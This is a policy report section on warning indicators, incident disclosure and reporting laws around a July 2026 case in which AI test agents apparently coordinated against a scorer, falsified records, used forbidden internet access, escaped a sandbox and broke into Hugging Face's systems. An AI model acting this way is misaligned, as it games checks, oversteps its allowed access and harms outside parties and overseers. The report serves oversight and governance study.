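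The institute proposes seven indicators. The last column of the table compares them with the public evidence about July.

| Indicator | What it means | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Weak: agents plotted against a scorer, but in readable text |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Strong for coordination |
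| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | A few cases; most attempts targeted software |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Little; some agents risked their own runs |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits | Strong |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Plausible, on OpenAI's account of the training |
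| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments | None public |

The institute also defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental failure of control. Level 1 is for behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. July's events are hard to place on this scale because OpenAI's agents were taking a test but broke into another company's working systems. A company could choose level 1 because of the test setting, or something much closer to level 4 because of what the agents did.

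The method's main advantage is that weak signs add up. Suppose a manager puts the chance that a test has got out of control at 1%, and each of three signs is four times as likely if it has. One sign raises the chance to about 4%, two raise it to 14%, and all three raise it to 39%. A manager who waits for proof will dismiss each sign in turn. By 27 June, people at OpenAI had seen a message board, forbidden internet access and a network scan, though not all of them had seen all three. The signs could have had a common innocent cause, in which case 39% would be too high, but it would still have been worth checking whether they did.

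OpenAI is now drawing up its own list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board alone should have been enough to trigger escalation.

### What outsiders can find out

A company's internal warnings help others only if the company shares them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

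The public currently depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In *AIPolitics 25*, Saunders credits OpenAI with publishing a list on 20 July of earlier containment failures that nobody else had discovered. In one, a model found a weakness in its sandbox in about an hour and used it to propose a change to public code on GitHub. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after publishing the list, but by then Hugging Face had gone public and called law enforcement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor, but it relies on news reports and so misses anything a company keeps to itself.

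The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the most detailed outside account of the incident, but OpenAI had considerable control over it. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

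The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI investigated and responded.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. In return, the investigators could state whether any important redaction lacked an agreed description, and they reported that none did. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. They could not use the main research model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using, so they could study what the agents had done but could not test what the same model would do under different conditions.

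In other respects, OpenAI was generous. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which invited them back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, and later received 1,196 found by a simple text search, which depended less on OpenAI's judgement. But they warned that relying on AI for the analysis could weaken the results (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

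Another LessWrong commenter argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove passages it disliked and refuse access or free computing next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, if necessary by law.

The investigators concede part of this, writing that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and think the investigation set a strong precedent.

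Much of the published material was embarrassing for OpenAI, so the redactions probably did little to protect its reputation. The scope limits seem more serious because they excluded the final week.

### Which incidents must companies report?

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois has too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American think tank AEI. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires reports of "serious incidents".

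| Law | In force in December 2026? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The California deadlines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

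These laws do not simply exempt internal tests, but an incident in one has to meet a demanding definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists four kinds of critical safety incident under New York's law, which takes some key definitions from California's:

- access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
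- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July incident. The incident caused no known deaths or injuries. The agents did falsify records, but OpenAI could argue that trying to fool an automated scorer did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, regards the veto as a mistake.

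Both states also require large developers to send regulators a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In New York, an incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These rules cover dangers that arise before a model's release. But a quarterly summary could easily have come too late in OpenAI's case, because its staff connected their agents with Hugging Face only 55 days after first seeing the message board.

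The EU's position is less clear. Its reporting duty has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The research model in the July tests was not intended for release, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it does, such as to people, property or critical infrastructure, so a break-in that exposed private code might not qualify.

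A short deadline would not have helped in July unless OpenAI had recognised the problem sooner. The company announced its involvement the day after discovering it, well within any of these deadlines. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, more than a week before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But the staff who handled the alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they would probably not have reported it to a regulator.

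In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It had earlier opposed the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law will also matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. An amendment that made unauthorised coordination or a break-in reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt, would cover a case like July's.

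### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Full transcripts can contain a lot of private information. The furniture firm's bookkeeping agent sees suppliers' bank details and perhaps employees' expense claims. A log that agents can't erase may also make it harder for the firm to delete somebody's data. The firm could encrypt the entries and destroy the key after a fixed period, which would make the text unreadable but leave the hash chain intact. It could also let software read everything but show people only the passages around an alarm. Privacy is a much weaker objection to monitoring internal tests like those in July, where the agents were working on test problems rather than for customers.

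Storing transcripts costs far less than examining them. At about four bytes a token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 megabytes, so 30,000 of them would take up 600 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $12 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. Having AI examine them all as closely as the outside investigators did would cost about $9 million. A company that can't afford to examine every transcript can still keep them all and go back to them when something looks wrong.

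Commercial secrecy is harder to assess, because outsiders can't see what a company is protecting. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld details of how it had trained and used the research model, and even when it removed part of one agent's name. Some of this information might help competitors, but outsiders can't judge whether the same thing could happen again without knowing how the model was trained. The investigators' private report suggests a compromise, in which people bound to confidentiality see the full evidence and tell the public whether anything important is missing. This arrangement would be more convincing if the company could not withdraw their access when it disliked what they found.
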